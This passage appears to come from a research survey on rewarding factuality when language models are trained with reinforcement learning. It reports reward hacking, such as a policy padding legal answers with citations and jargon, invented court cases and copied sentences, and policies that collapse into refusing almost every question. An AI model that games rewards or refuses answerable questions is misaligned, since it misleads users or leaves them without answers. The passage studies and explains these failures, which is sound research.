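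*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* builds its checklist from the model's own knowledge. The researchers sampled eight answers to each question from the base model and kept the important claims that Wikipedia supported. On one test, rewarding truthfulness alone raised the precision of a 14-billion-parameter model from 43.5% to 72.4% but cut recall from 66.1% to 36.9%. Putting half the weight on the checklist gave 55.2% precision and 68.1% recall. Because the checklist contains only facts the base model can already state, it rewards the policy for using its knowledge without pushing it to guess.

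### When the policy should abstain

For a short question, the reward determines how confident a policy should be before it answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common scheme that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. If the policy is right with probability p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is better than abstaining when p is above c/(1 + c). The same calculation gives the threshold for other rewards.

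| Reward | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answering is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for right answers only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed penalty, c = 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Fixed penalty, c = 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.67 |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

The binary reward never scores an answer higher than an abstention, so the reward alone gives the policy no incentive to answer. Chen and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to keep it answering when it is confident. This worked fairly well on PopQA, a test of factual recall. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers made the policy answer every question, it did as well as it had originally, so training had not erased the facts.

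KnowRL gave less reassuring results in Amatya and colleagues' test on 500 SimpleQA questions. Its released model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but its refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Several of Amatya and colleagues' own training runs also ended with the policy refusing almost everything.

*KARL* (2026) explains how even a fixed penalty can lead to this collapse. On a hard question, a policy's sampled responses may include only wrong answers and abstentions. GRPO then favours abstaining, even if its reward is only slightly higher than a wrong answer's. Once the policy abstains in every sample, the rewards are all equal and training on that question stops, even if the policy could have learned to answer it. Setting the right threshold is therefore not enough if the policy starts abstaining every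 time before training has shown which questions it can answer.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

In *Better Call Reward*, by contrast, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correctness.

As the reward rose, accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The average response grew from 107 words to 193 and contained about eleven times as many citations and legal terms. The share of responses ending in a clear "yes" or "no" fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, which accounts for the whole drop in accuracy. The policy got 65.7% of the 35 or so questions it still answered right, compared with 55.6% of those it answered before training, but 35 answers are too few to show an improvement.

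The policy may not have learned to avoid answering. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and the experiment cut every response off at 256 tokens. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many were probably cut off before they reached the answer. Testing the trained policy with a higher limit would settle this, but Sahoo and Shenk have not done so.

A small reward for correctness would not have prevented the collapse. The researchers estimated that a bare correct answer scored about −1.1 and a typical response late in training about 1.0, so the reward for correctness would have had to exceed 2 points for the bare answer to score higher.

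### Which failures better fact-checking would fix

Chen and colleagues tested a more realistic reward that barely responds to facts, a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. In an example they give, correcting a factual error raised this rating by only 0.1. Training Qwen3-8B on the rating increased its long-form hallucination rate from 61.9% to 65.4%, while training it on the binary reward with the same prompts and algorithm reduced the rate to 37.5%. The two rewards differ in more than factual sensitivity, since only the binary one had access to sources, but the result is still fairly direct evidence that a policy becomes more factual only if its reward responds to errors.

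For any particular failure, a developer can hand-correct all the factual labels for the responses that receive high rewards, then recompute the rewards. If those responses still receive high rewards, something other than labelling errors is causing the failure.

| Failure | Would correct factual labels fix it? | What the reward needs |
|---|---|---|
| An error barely lowers a quality rating | Yes | A larger penalty for errors |
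| An invented detail passes because no source contradicts it | Yes | Better evidence on obscure topics |
| An invented court case earns credit as a citation | Yes | A check that the case exists |
| Two safe claims beat eighteen right out of twenty | No | Credit for coverage |
| Facts about immigration law replace a biography | No | A stronger relevance term |
| Copied sentences replace an answer | No | Credit for the policy's own statements |
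| The policy refuses most questions | No | A confidence threshold, and enough attempts to learn from |

The two groups overlap, because a checker's mistakes can also reduce coverage. In Amatya and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, annotators confirmed 97% of the claims that VeriScore accepted but only 65% of its rejections, counting only the claims on which both annotators agreed. A policy trained on VeriScore would therefore lose reward for many claims that the evidence supports, and the easiest way to avoid the loss is to leave them out. A more accurate checker would remove this reason to omit claims, but the policy would still need a reward for including more of them.
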